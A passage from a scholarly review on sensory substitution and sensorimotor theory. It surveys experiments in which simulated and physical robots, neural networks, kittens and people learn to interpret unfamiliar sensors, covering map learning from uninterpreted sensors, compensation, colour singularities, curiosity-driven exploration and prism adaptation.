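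Kupers and colleagues trained people with a device that delivers camera images to the tongue as small electric pulses. They stimulated the participants' visual cortex with a magnetic coil before and after the training. Before training, no one felt anything on the tongue. Afterwards, three of eight people blind from an early age and one of five who had lost their sight later felt tingling there. Briscoe reports that sighted participants saw only flashes of light.

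Hurley and Noë argued that what an experience is like can depend on where a signal comes from rather than on which part of the brain handles it. The tingling supports this claim, since activity in the visual cortex led to a feeling of touch. But it counts against their more specific claim that touch signals from a camera come to feel visual. A defender of the sensorimotor theory could reply that a magnetic pulse does not change with the person's movements as a camera image does, so the theory never predicted a visual experience here. This reply is fair, but it also means that the experiment cannot support the theory.

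Users do not clearly describe the experience as belonging to any one sense. In a study by Auvray of blindfolded sighted people, many found that the vOICe felt more like seeing when they located objects and more like hearing when they identified them. Some compared it to sonar. A sensorimotor theorist can explain this, because locating and identifying involve different movements and so different sensorimotor contingencies. But a sighted person can also picture an object after working out where it is, and may mistake the mental image for sight.

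On balance, there is good evidence that people can learn to find and recognise things through an unfamiliar channel, and that exploring for themselves helps them greatly. The TACTOS results and the dental chair support the sensorimotor side here. The evidence that these people see is poor, and the brain stimulation results suggest that at least some of them still feel touch. Users may well perceive objects at a distance by touch, in which case both sides are partly right. If Deroy and Auvray are right about reading, the human results are less encouraging for a naive agent than they seem, because everyone in these experiments, including those blind from birth, already knew about objects and space from other senses. A naive agent would have no such knowledge to connect the new code to.

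### Signs to look for in a machine

Researchers could look for the following signs without relying on anything the machine says about itself:

- The agent moves its sensor in ways that make the signal informative, for example by following a border, and it learns less when it cannot do so.
- It responds to the source of the signal. Its estimate of where an object is stays the same when its own movement changes the signal, but changes when the object moves.
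- Its skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of object, and to a sensor mounted in a different place, with little new training.
- It outperforms an identical agent that receives a scrambled version of the signal, on tasks that the other sensors cannot solve alone.
- Training with the new sensor changes how the agent interprets its older sensors, and the change persists for a time after the new signal stops.
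- A false signal misleads the agent even when it would do better to ignore it. In a person this suggests that use has become automatic, but in a machine it counts for little unless other signs are present, because very simple programs are rigid too.

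## Working out what an unlabelled sensor responds to

A naive agent starts with less than the people who learned to use the skin camera or the compass belt. It has only two streams of numbers, the signals it receives and the commands it sends, and the signals are not labelled to show which comes from a camera and which from a battery gauge. Since the 1990s, a few researchers have studied how much an algorithm in this position can learn about its body and surroundings. They have worked mostly in simulation, where they can check the algorithm's results against the world they built.

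### From raw numbers to a map

In an early and unusually complete attempt, *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) simulated a robot in a room six metres long and four metres wide. The robot passed 29 numbers between 0 and 1 to its learning program. Twenty-four came from a ring of sensors that measured the distance to the nearest object, up to one metre. One of these sensors was broken and always gave 0.2. Another number was the battery voltage, and the last four made up a compass, with a 1 for the direction the robot was most nearly facing. The program could send back two numbers, which set the speeds of the robot's right and left treads. It had no information about what any of the numbers meant.

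The program began by grouping the sensors. It made the robot wander for five minutes, with a new random command every second, and then compared every pair of sensors. If x_i(t) is the reading of sensor i at time t, the average difference between sensors i and j over n readings is

d(i, j) = (1/n) Σ |x_i(t) − x_j(t)|.

Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same wall, so d is small for them. The program also compared how often each sensor gave each range of values, since an on-off touch sensor has a very different record from a light sensor. It linked two sensors if they were close on both measures, then grouped all sensors connected by a chain of links, because sensors on opposite sides of the ring have little in common directly. This put all 23 working distance sensors in one group. The broken sensor and the battery gauge each stayed alone, but so did each of the four compass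 signals, even though they belonged to one instrument.

The program then worked out the layout of the ring by searching for an arrangement of 23 points in which the distance between any two points matched d for the corresponding sensors. An exact match could require as many as 22 dimensions, so the program kept only those that accounted for most of the variation, of which there were two. In these two dimensions, the points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor should have been.

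Once the program had a layout of the sensors, it could measure motion. When a pattern of readings passes from one sensor to its neighbour, something has moved across the ring, whatever the pattern is. The robot tried a range of tread commands many times in different places, and the program averaged the motion that followed each one. It then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding a few basic patterns that combine to produce many others. Two of the basic patterns matched commands that the robot could give. Running the treads in opposite directions turned it on the spot, and running them at about the same speed moved it forward. The program had found the two independent ways the robot could move. It found the same two controls for a simulated robot with a different drive, which took separate commands for turning and advancing.

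The program then generated new quantities from the readings and kept those that it could control predictably. One was the distance to a nearby wall. Turning did not change this distance. Advancing reduced it when the robot faced the wall, increased it when the robot faced away, and hardly changed it when the robot moved alongside the wall. These relationships are sensorimotor contingencies, and they are enough for the robot to follow a wall by advancing and making small turns to hold the distance steady.

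Such behaviours reduce a continuous room to a network of places. A behaviour stops where a new choice becomes available, for example at a corner, and the program stores the readings there as a "view". The program also records which behaviour leads from one view to another, and these records can be used to build a map. In the demonstration, a person chose among the learned behaviours. The robot passed through 12 different views on its way around the room, and the program recognised one when the robot returned to it. Pierce and Kuipers described how to turn such records into a full map, including how to tell apart places that look alike, but did not carry out this last step.

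The program could reuse what it had learned about its body in a different room. Pierce and Kuipers moved the robot to a T-shaped room and erased its behaviours but kept its model of its sensors and treads. The robot learned suitable behaviours again, and these then worked in an empty room with no further learning.

The program failed in other rooms. In one that was six metres long and only half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the ring tended to give similar readings because both walls were always close, so the program placed those sensors near each other. The best layout then needed four dimensions, and the program counted three basic movements instead of two. In the terms of the sensorimotor theory, it had treated a regularity due to the room as one due to the apparatus. In a circular room three metres across, the program identified turning and advancing correctly but found nothing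 it could control. The robot could not travel far beside a curved wall before its distance from the wall changed, so the effect of advancing looked unpredictable.

The program also started with more than the word "naive" suggests. Pierce and Kuipers supplied it with statistics, control theory and a short list of ways to build new quantities from old ones. In their simulation, the sensors had no noise and only the robot moved. A later progress report, *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2001), called the 1997 result a solution to "a very restricted version of this problem".

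### A robot dog with a scrambled camera

The measure d has a weakness that matters for new sensors, because it works only if related sensors report on the same scale. If one light sensor reported brightness and its neighbour reported darkness, their readings would differ greatly even though each could be calculated from the other. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani (2006), in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, replaced d with a measure from information theory:

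D(X, Y) = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X).

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about sensor X's reading once sensor Y's reading is known. D is zero whenever each sensor's reading determines the other's, whatever scales the sensors use. For the bright and dark sensors, d would be large but D would be zero.

Olsson and his co-authors tested the method on a physical robot, Sony's AIBO dog, which sat in front of two cluttered desks and moved its head at random. The program received 100 pixels with no indication of where each one belonged. From 6,000 frames it worked out that the pixels lay in a two-dimensional field and recovered their arrangement, although the resulting map could be rotated or mirror-reversed. The average error for a square field was 0.051, where 0 means perfect relative positions and a random layout scores about 0.52. The method also worked when some of the pixels measured only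 red light, others only green and others only blue.

The program then made the head perform each of eight movements 50 times and recorded how the image flowed across the recovered map. The robot could then use what it had learned to make basic visually guided movements, which the researchers tested by projecting a moving picture on a wall. The mirror reversal did not impair these movements, because the program had learned their effects on the same reversed map.

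This shows that at least the first steps work with a real camera. But each pixel still arrived on its own channel. If each channel had instead carried a different weighted sum of all 100 pixels, neither d nor D could have revealed which pixels were neighbours.

### What does not depend on the sensor's code

A group in Paris that included O'Regan looked for properties that would survive even this kind of mixing. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues (2003), in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors and effectors*, describe the agent's situation with a single law:

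S = φ(M, E).

M stands for the motor commands, E for the state of the environment and S for the resulting sensory input. The function φ covers everything in between, including the muscles, the physics of light and sound, the sensors and the wiring. The algorithm has access to M and S but not to E or φ.

Their example is a light sensor with unknown characteristics in a world that contains a single lamp. Suppose that the sensor's reading depends only on its distance r from the lamp, so that s = g(r), where g might be almost anything. One sensor could give 5 at a distance of one metre, and another could give 0.3 or −40, so the values reveal very little. But for each sensor, the reading is the same at every point on a sphere centred on the lamp. The physics of the situation determines these spheres, so they don't depend on which sensor is used.

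In general, let f be a transformation of the commands and the environment together that leaves the input unchanged, so that φ(f(M, E)) = φ(M, E) for every M and E. In the lamp world, f could be any rotation of the sensor around the lamp. Suppose the code then changes because the sensor is rewired or replaced with another that provides the same information. The new input is h(φ(M, E)), where h is a reversible function. Because h is reversible, two inputs are equal under the new code exactly when they are equal under the old one, so the same transformations leave the input unchanged under both codes.

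The set of transformations that leave the input unchanged is therefore the same for every code. Philipona and colleagues also state the converse, that two sensorimotor laws with the same set can differ only in their code. So the set determines everything about the law that does not depend on how the sensors encode the world. O'Regan and Noë's straight line is a special case, because it stimulates the same receptors as the eye moves along it.

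It is not obvious how an algorithm could find these transformations. By definition they produce no change in the input, and they partly take place in an environment that the algorithm cannot observe. The solution is to consider the body and the environment separately. Suppose that an animal's head and everything around it shift one centimetre to the left. The input stays the same. The effect of the head's movement must therefore cancel the effect of the surroundings' movement. For small changes dM and dE,

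(∂φ/∂M) dM + (∂φ/∂E) dE = 0.

Moving the head to the left changes the input exactly as moving the surroundings to the right would. The algorithm can therefore look for changes in the input that the agent can cause by moving and that also occur while the agent keeps still.

### The virtual rat

Philipona and colleagues tried this on the simulated head of a rat. Each eye had 40 light-sensitive cells scattered at random over its retina, and the head had eight whiskers and two ears that measured loudness. The world consisted of nine light sources, which the ears and whiskers could detect too. The simulation mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 sensory channels. It also set 16 parameters of the head and eyes from random combinations of 300 motor channels, so no single sensory or motor channel corresponded to a cell, an ear or a muscle.

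Let A be the set of small changes in the input that the rat can cause while the lights stay still. Let B be the set of small changes that the lights can cause while the rat stays still. The dimension of each set is the number of independent changes from which one can build all the others. For any two such sets,

dim(A ∩ B) = dim A + dim B − dim(A + B).

A ∩ B contains the changes that the rat and the lights can each cause, and A + B contains every combination of changes from the two sets.

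The first number, dim A, was 14. Of the 16 parameters, six set the position and orientation of the head. Each eye had three more for its direction, one for the pupil and one for the eyelids. But narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelids both simply reduced the light entering the eye, so together they counted as one way of changing the input. This removed one parameter per eye. The second number, dim B, was 27, because each of the nine lights could move in three dimensions. When the algorithm pooled the two sets, it found only 35 independent changes instead of 41. Hence

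14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

The six shared changes come from moving the head as a rigid body, which can shift along three axes and rotate about three. The table below shows how the total of 35 arises.

| Change in the input | Can the rat cause it? | Can the lights cause it? | Independent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head moves rigidly relative to all the lights | yes | yes | 6 |
| Eyes turn in the head | yes | no | 6 |
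| More or less light enters each eye | yes | no | 2 |
| Lights move relative to one another | no | yes | 21 |

The researchers did not give the algorithm these facts about the rat. It collected examples of how the input changed and estimated how many independent changes they contained. The law φ was far from linear, since turning an eye does not add a fixed amount to each signal. But for very small movements, the change in the input is proportional to the change in the commands, so the algorithm could use linear algebra. It also produced motor commands for the six shared changes. These commands moved the head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids in an uncoordinated way.

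Ordinary n-dimensional space allows n independent shifts and n(n − 1)/2 independent rotations, which gives three rigid movements in a plane, six in three dimensions and ten in four. *Is there something out there?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) had already used such a count to deduce the dimension of a simulated organism's space, but its estimation method needed unrealistically accurate signals and was much less stable than the rat's algorithm.

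Finding six independent movements is not enough to show that space has three dimensions, because six independent shifts in a six-dimensional space would give the same count. An algorithm can tell these cases apart by checking whether the order of two movements matters. Two shifts have the same result in either order, but two rotations about different axes generally do not. Philipona and colleagues worked out the mathematics for this test but did not include it in their simulation, so the six movements their algorithm found were arbitrary mixtures of shifts and rotations.

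The simulation also made the procedure easier by keeping the lights still while the rat moved, and then keeping the rat still while the lights moved. A robot outside a simulation could stay still itself but could not stop its surroundings from moving. It would have to recognise when they were still, perhaps by repeating a movement and checking whether the same input came back.

### Compensation

The mathematician Henri Poincaré had the underlying idea about a century earlier, when he asked how people come to know about space. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) illustrates it with a person standing in front of a red ball. If the ball moves one metre to the side, the image on the person's retina changes, but the person can restore the original image by walking one metre in the same direction. Undoing a change in the world's effect on the senses by moving oneself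 is called compensation. If the ball turned blue instead, walking would not restore the original image.

A naive agent can use compensation to tell changes of place from other changes. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) points out that at first such an agent can distinguish only between changes that follow its own commands and changes that occur while it keeps still. Some changes can happen either way, and an outside observer would call these movements in space. Laflaquière and his co-authors think this explains why we experience space as we do. We share space with the things around us because either we or they can cause or cancel the same change. Space also seems independent of its contents, because the same step compensates for the same shift of any object.

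Terekhov and O'Regan turned Poincaré's idea into a procedure. Their simplest agent has one light receptor, which a muscle slides back and forth inside its body. The agent receives a reading p of the muscle's state, but this reading may be a distorted measure of the receptor's position. The agent scans the scene and records the light at every value of p. After the scene has moved, it scans again. It then pairs each old value of p with the new value p′ at which it records the same light.

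Suppose, for illustration, that p = x², where x is the receptor's position in centimetres, and that the scene moves one centimetre to the right. The receptor now finds at x + 1 what it previously found at x. The agent will pair 4 with 9, 9 with 16 and so on, following the rule

p′ = (√p + 1)².

This rule does not depend on what the scene contains, since a different scene that moved by the same amount would give the same pairs. The rule is therefore the agent's representation of a one-centimetre displacement, in units that only this agent has. With a single receptor, two places will often match by accident, but accidental matches become rare when many receptors must match at once.

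Terekhov and O'Regan simulated a two-dimensional agent with nine light receptors on a sliding retina. The agent learned 8,281 such rules from scenes of randomly placed lights. It could recognise that a circle, a square, a triangle and a star had all moved by the same amount, although each changed the input differently. It could distinguish its own jump from a jump during which the scene also stretched. It recognised that different routes with the same start and end amounted to the same displacement, which gave it a basic notion of relative position.

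The virtual rat and the sliding retina show that, at least under favourable conditions, a naive agent could discover some of the spatial notions that O'Regan and Noë's engineers already had. But the amount of exploration and computation required is a serious obstacle. Terekhov and O'Regan assumed that the agent had enough memory and computing power, and their retina visited a grid of 201 by 201 positions for each scan. With the same spacing, a head with six independent movements would have to visit 201⁶ positions, or about 66 trillion.

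What such an agent counts as space depends on what it can do. The retina in the simulation could slide but not rotate, so the agent treated an object's position as spatial but not its orientation. An agent that could stretch its retina, in a world where things often stretched, would count stretching as a kind of movement. The virtual rat could have made a similar mistake if the nine lights had also been able to dim together. Dim B would then have been 28, but the joint total would have stayed at 35, because narrowing both pupils would have had the same effect on the input. The count would have come to 14 + 28 − 35 = 7, with brightness as an extra dimension.

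The most extreme case is an agent that senses only sound. Its one sensor is a hair cell that responds most strongly to a single pitch, which the agent can change by stiffening or loosening the cell. When a chord moves up the scale, the agent can restore the earlier response by retuning the cell. The same pairing rule works for single notes and chords. The agent therefore acquires counterparts of displacement and relative position, with musical intervals in place of distances, although it never moves and receives no information about where anything is.

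Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that our own space could be a construct that simplifies what our limited senses and actions provide, and that there may be no physical space at all. The sound agent shows that an agent can arrive at notions of space without physical space behind them. But it gives little reason to doubt that physical space exists, because the regularities in the visual simulations came from a space the programmers had built in. The practical consequence is that a robot fitted with a new sensor may find a real and useful structure in the signal that has nothing to do with where things are.

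### Colour

An object's colour is not spatial by this test, since no movement of the agent can turn a blue ball red. But movement can change the light that a surface sends to the eye, for example when someone tilts the surface or carries it from shade into sunlight. In *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities in reflection properties*, Philipona and O'Regan (2006) looked for laws governing these changes. They treated the colour of a surface as the way the surface transforms light, rather than as a particular signal in the eye.

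The human eye has three types of colour receptor, so three numbers describe its response to any light. Let u be the response to the light falling on a surface and v the response to the light that the surface reflects. To a good approximation, v = Ku, where K is a three-by-three matrix that is fixed for each surface. For most surfaces, v varies in three dimensions as the lighting changes. For certain reds, greens and blues it varies almost along a line, and for a certain yellow almost within a plane. Mathematicians call such a K nearly singular. The surfaces whose K is closest to singular are almost the same as those that speakers of many languages pick as the best examples of red, yellow, green and blue.

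This could explain why these four colours seem more basic than, say, turquoise, since their signals vary in a simpler way when the light changes. The philosophers Kent Johnson and Wayne Wright argue in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan* that the index of singularity is mathematically and empirically faulty, and that the comparison with colour names lacks quantitative analysis.

Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) later tested whether the pattern came from the lighting, the surfaces or the eye. Their paper, *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, used a slightly modified calculation and found that the pattern depended mainly on how the surfaces reflect light. It held for many kinds of lighting and for simulated sensors fundamentally different from human receptors. This fits the claim that the kind of sensor matters less than the laws its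 signals follow. However, the calculation uses both u and v, and an agent looking at a surface receives only v. To learn K, the agent would also need a way to measure the incoming light, such as a white surface nearby.

### Sensors that break the assumptions

All these methods need informative sensors. Philipona and colleagues assumed that, while the agent keeps still, any two different states of the environment produce different inputs. A bumper that registers only contact falls far short of this because it gives the same reading almost everywhere in a room. Even with good distance sensors, Pierce and Kuipers's program could fail if it had only four, because neighbouring sensors might then have too little in common to form a group.

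A compass reading depends on which way the agent faces but not on where it is, so the agent can at best use it to detect turning. Compensation also requires changes that the agent did not cause, and magnetic north hardly ever moves. A robot could learn how its own turns change the signal, but to discover that it can compensate for a change, it would need someone or something else to turn it, as the motorised chair turned the people who heard a waterfall in the north.

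The simulated rat's sensors responded instantly. Philipona and colleagues chose this for simplicity and thought their approach could also handle laws that vary over time, but they did not simulate any. Many chemical sensors take seconds or longer to respond to a gas and to recover afterwards, so their present reading depends partly on where the robot was earlier. A movement that returns the robot to its starting point may therefore not restore the signal. Skin receptors that adapt to steady pressure break the assumption of an instant response in a similar way.

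Noise is especially harmful to methods that rely on small changes. A Geiger counter near a weak source clicks at irregular intervals, and over a short movement this random variation can easily exceed the effect of the movement. Kuipers and colleagues found that rates of change calculated from physical robots' data were "notoriously noisy". Sonar also has an error that averaging does not remove. A smooth wall can reflect the pulse away from the sensor, so that the wall seems much farther away than it is. Two neighbouring sensors may then give very different readings of the same wall.

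Later researchers relaxed some of these conditions. Olsson and his co-authors had already shown that smoothly varying sensor values were unnecessary for recovering a layout. Laflaquière and colleagues recovered distances, not just the number of dimensions. They simulated a four-jointed arm carrying a simple eye that looked at an object made of ten lights. When the object moved, the arm could compensate from many starting postures. The required joint movements differed, but they all compensated for the same displacement, so the agent could treat them as equal in length. After ten rounds of adjustment, a straight path in the agent's internal map corresponded to a straight path of the eye. In another simulation with a jointed arm, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) recovered the eye's orientation as well as its position.

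These results show that the structure of space is present in the signals, but they don't show how long an agent would need to find it. *Discovering space* calculated many of the compensating postures from the known geometry of the arm instead of making the agent search for them. Other researchers have since trained neural networks to predict their next input and found that a map of space can emerge during training.

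The arm also had a fixed base. Once a robot can drive around, the same posture produces different inputs in different places, so M and E no longer determine S. *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction for a Naive Agent* (Godon, Argentieri and Gas, 2020) solves this by describing the agent's actions in terms of changes instead of postures. The agent learns to predict how each action will transform its input. If the predictions for two actions cancel out, the actions undo each other, and if the predictions for two sequences of actions agree, the sequences lead to the same result. The agent can therefore work out how its movements combine without knowing where it is.

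Godon and his co-authors had to assume that the agent can reverse every action, even if only indirectly. A robot that drops off a ledge and cannot get back up violates this assumption. They also describe each action only by its start and end, ignoring force, speed and the path between. In 2003, Philipona and colleagues set the final aim of extracting objects from the sensorimotor law with no prior knowledge of the sensors. This is harder than finding space because the agent must work out which parts of its surroundings move together. In most of these simulations, the lights either moved as a single rigid scene or had no lasting connection to one another.

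## Which exploration and learning history teaches what

The virtual rat learned from a convenient history in which it and the lights never moved at the same time. A robot in an ordinary room has to learn from whatever mixture of its own movements and outside changes it gets, and it can learn much more from some mixtures than from others.

### Three histories for the same network

To find out how much the timing of outside changes matters, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, trained one kind of neural network on three different histories. The network receives the agent's present posture, its present sensory reading and a future posture, and has to predict the reading that will come with the future posture. An encoder first turns each posture m into three numbers, h. A second part of the network, G, then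 makes the prediction:

predicted s(t+1) = G(h(t), h(t+1), s(t)).

Training only reduces the error of this prediction. It does not reward h for resembling space, and the network never receives the sensor's true position p. The researchers compared h with p outside the network.

In the first history, the world shifted between the two readings of every pair. In the second, it never moved. In the third, it stayed still during each pair and shifted before the next. The world therefore moved once per pair in both the first and third histories, and only the timing differed.

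A still world should be enough for an agent to learn which places lie next to each other. Two postures that put the sensor in the same place give the same reading, and postures that put it in neighbouring places give similar readings. A network that gives such postures similar codes can use what it learned about one to predict the reading for another. But the agent can't learn distances this way, because the readings may change quickly in one part of the room and slowly in another.

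Distances become available when the world shifts between movements. Suppose that the sensor finds the readings s₁ and s₂ at positions p₁ and p₂. The world then shifts by δ, and the sensor finds the same readings at p₁′ = p₁ + δ and p₂′ = p₂ + δ. It follows that

p₂′ − p₁′ = p₂ − p₁.

Both motor changes lead from s₁ to s₂, so the agent can treat them as the same displacement. This is compensation again, and here it makes prediction easier.

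Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz ran two simulations 50 times each, with new random settings for each run. The simpler one was a grid of 10 by 10 squares with opposite edges joined, so that a sensor leaving on one side came back on the other. Each square gave a reading of four numbers. The agent controlled three motor numbers. Two set the sensor's position, and the third had no effect. In the other simulation, an arm with three joints and a small colour camera explored a room containing 16 simple objects. The network received the camera's 768 values as a plain list, with no indication of which pixels were neighbours. Each run supplied 150,000 pairs of random postures. The table gives the results for the grid.

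| When the world moved | Prediction | Layout of space in h | Distances in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| During each movement | poor | not reliable | not reliable |
| Never | good | yes | only roughly |
| Between movements | good | yes | yes |

"Distances" has a limited meaning here, because the researchers removed any overall stretch or slant before comparing h with p. The network had learned to represent equal steps in the same direction as equal, but it did not have to learn how long a step to the side is compared with a step forward.

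The room was an exception, because the network learned a rough layout of space even when the room moved during every one of the agent's movements. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this to the walls. A camera on an arm stretched out to the right never gets the view from the far left of the room, so over the whole history each posture has its own typical range of views, and these ranges change gradually with position. The grid lacked this clue because its edges were joined, which let the agent encounter any square in any posture. When the room stayed still, distant places sometimes looked alike and the network gave them similar codes, a problem that did not occur in the grid. Once the room moved between the agent's movements, the agent could tell such places apart.

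These results held when h had 25 numbers instead of three, and when the agent had more complicated bodies. But the simulated world always shifted as a whole, and the camera never turned. The network learned from a stored record of random movements. The record had to pair each movement with its reading, but the network did not have to choose the movements.

More data will therefore not always help an agent learn to use a new sensor. If a robot carries a gas detector through a gusty yard and the gas drifts before each movement ends, the robot may collect thousands of hours of the least useful kind of history.

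### From random movement to objects

*Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for a naive agent to build several kinds of perception from such records. The agent begins by moving at random, which roboticists call motor babbling. It sorts its experiences into a limited number of states and counts how often each state leads to each other one. A sensorimotor contingency appears as a group of states that often lead to one another but rarely to states outside the group. These groups can be found with spectral clustering, a standard method.

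The researchers first used this to let an agent discover that it has an environment. The agent turned a single distance sensor in front of a wall that occasionally moved among 15 positions. The algorithm sorted the agent's experiences into 430 states and then into groups that matched the wall's positions. If the wall had never moved, the agent could have predicted everything from its own movements and would have had no evidence that anything else existed. When the wall moves, the agent passes from one group to another. None of its own commands can cause this, so it can classify the change as external.

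The method works only if the world changes less often than the agent acts. If the wall moves on one step in a hundred, at least 99% of the agent's steps stay within one group, and the groups stand out. If the wall instead jumps to a random one of its 15 positions at every step, only about one step in fifteen stays within a group. That is no more than chance, so the algorithm cannot detect the groups.

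To distinguish objects from their background, an agent also needs experience of the background changing. Laflaquière and Hemion (2015), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, define an object for a naive agent as a set of readings that the agent can reliably reach from one another by known movements, whatever the surroundings. For example, the same eye movement leads from the cap of a bottle to its label wherever the bottle stands. They simulated a strip of 150 cells that contained an object 40 cells long, and moved the object 350 times. The algorithm found the object, but it also identified the background as a second object, because the background had never changed and its parts had stayed together almost as reliably as the object's. When they gave the background a 5% chance of changing with each new scene, only the object still formed a reliable group.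 The method also separated three overlapping objects in a two-dimensional world.

An agent can therefore learn that two things are separate only if they sometimes move separately, whatever sensor it uses. A robot that had only ever encountered a warm engine inside the same car would have no grounds for treating the engine's heat and the car's heat as belonging to different things.

The agent also has to learn about the sensor itself. Laflaquière (2018), in *Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies*, simulated an eye with a sharp centre and eight coarser patches around it. The same corner produces different signals in the centre and at the edge, but a suitable eye movement consistently turns one signal into the other. Laflaquière argues that an agent can discover this only by exploring, because the two signals need not resemble each other. This seems too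 strong, because a recording from a moving camera would also show one signal following the other, even if it contained no commands. Such a recording would not show which command produces the change, though, and an agent needs to know that to bring something into the centre of its view.

*Grounding Perception* also shows how an agent can separate apparatus-related from object-related contingencies. In scenes of white squares on black, a simulated camera learned how images shift across its visual field, but also that a vertical edge usually stays a vertical edge when the camera moves up or down. In scenes of random noise, it learned only the regularities due to the camera. Pierce and Kuipers's robot, which mistook the closeness of two walls for a fact about its own sensors, might have avoided the error by visiting rooms of different shapes.

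These demonstrations do not amount to a full course of development. The researchers used a slightly different algorithm for each discovery, told the clustering method how many groups to expect, and arranged the first scene so that the objects did not overlap. They hoped each group could become a building block for the next round of learning, but none of the three agents built on another's results.

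### Choosing what to explore

Random movement was enough for these small worlds, but it would be hopeless for a head with six independent movements and trillions of positions to visit. Laflaquière and colleagues therefore expect larger problems to require intrinsic motivation, in which the agent is rewarded for its own learning instead of for success at a task.

The simplest form of curiosity sends the agent wherever its predictions are worst. This has a well-known weakness, since the agent may spend all its time on something that nobody could predict, such as the static on an untuned television. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner (2007) proposed following learning progress instead. For each kind of situation, the agent keeps a record of its average error and computes

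progress = earlier average error − recent average error.

Suppose a robot with a new microphone can face a silent wall, listen to static, or turn its head near a humming fan. Its prediction error stays at 0 at the wall and at 0.5 with the static. Near the fan, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as the robot learns how turning changes the hum. A robot that seeks high error will switch to the static as soon as its error near the fan starts to fall, while one that seeks progress will stay with the fan until it has little left to learn there. Oudeyer and his colleagues tested seeking progress with a robot dog on a play mat, which went from random movements to more organised actions on the toys there.

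Learning progress could also help an agent find a suitable history. A robot can't stop other things from moving, but it can spend its time where they mostly keep still. If everything around it changes during each movement, its errors will stay high, its progress will be close to zero and it should go elsewhere. But progress may be slow at first even when there is much to learn. A sensor that takes a minute to respond could look like noise to an agent that compares only one moment with the next, and the agent would give up on it too early.

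### Kittens in a carousel

Whether a perceiver has to produce its own movements is an old question in biology. The best-known experiment on it is Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 study of kittens, which *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes along with its long aftermath. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. In each pair, one kitten walked and a mechanism used its movements to carry the other, so that both received similar visual stimulation. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparent deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, while those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so.

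Held's group tested whether the carried kittens could see the drop but had become reluctant to respond to anything they saw. Each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. The kittens later passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. A general reluctance cannot explain this difference, since both eyes belonged to the same animal. The group also found that kittens which had first been passengers needed more hours of active experience than others to learn a simple visual response, so riding had apparently done some harm.

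Other researchers later challenged this conclusion by repeating the experiment with two changes. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and let others start their own cart by lifting their heads against a switch. These kittens learned to discriminate depth, although they never walked in the light. The researchers concluded that the original passive kittens had failed because they weren't paying attention. But Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that all these kittens could still move their eyes and heads, and may have learned a good deal by doing so. The results suggest that kittens don't need to walk to learn depth discrimination, but leave open whether they need some movement of their own.

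Froese and Ortiz-Garin also identify a confound that affects much of this research. In a virtual-reality version with mice, one mouse controlled the display and the other saw the same images whatever it did. The second mouse's visual cortex developed less well. That mouse lacked both control and any stable relation between its running and what it saw. Either could explain the result, and by the reasoning of the three-history experiment, the lack of a stable relation would be enough.

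To separate the two, Froese and Ortiz-Garin built a box in which two blindfolded people held devices attached to the same sliding bar. The devices turned distance into vibration. One person moved the bar and the other let it carry their hand, so both felt practically the same movements and vibrations. The 35 pairs had to decide which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. The researchers found no evidence that the person in control had an advantage beyond the information that movement provides. However, several participants said they solved the task with strategies that did not involve perceiving space. Participants also received no feedback during the experiment, so the results are better evidence of how people use a signal than of how they learn one.

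### Goggles that turn the world around

Adults can relearn the link between seeing and moving after it changes. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and he gradually learned to get around in them. People wearing such lenses have to learn new movements to do familiar things. But the world may not come to look normal again. In the 1990s, David Linden and colleagues had four people wear inverting glasses for six to ten days. The wearers soon acted competently but did not report seeing the world upright.

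Most of Held's own experiments used prisms that shifted the view to one side. People saw their hand through such a prism while they moved it themselves, while an experimenter moved it for them, or while it stayed still. Only those who had moved their own hands corrected for the shift. People who walked around with prisms also adapted, but people in a wheelchair did not, whether an experimenter pushed them or they drove it themselves. Held's group inferred that people must practise the movement that is to be corrected, in this case walking. Bermejo and colleagues think that those who drove the wheelchair would have adapted eventually, since they were learning a very unfamiliar skill.

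Several laboratories failed to repeat Held's results. Some found as much adaptation with passive as with active movement, and others found adaptation without any movement. One explanation is that a person looking through a prism can feel that the hand is not where it appears to be. This mismatch is the same whoever moves the hand, so the person could learn from it either way. By the 1970s, most researchers in the field thought that active movement helps adaptation but is not essential, because it helps by making certain information available.

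Bermejo and colleagues reply that "active" and "passive" are matters of degree. A person can start a movement, control its course or merely keep track of it, and a passenger who follows the scene with interest is active in some of these ways. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost every successful learner will count as active if paying attention is enough.

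### Sight that comes late

The kittens in the carousel had little early visual experience outside the sessions. The effects of early visual exposure and movement are easier to separate in people born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Before surgery, they can walk, reach and turn their heads but cannot see patterns, so a general lack of movement cannot explain any trouble they have afterwards.

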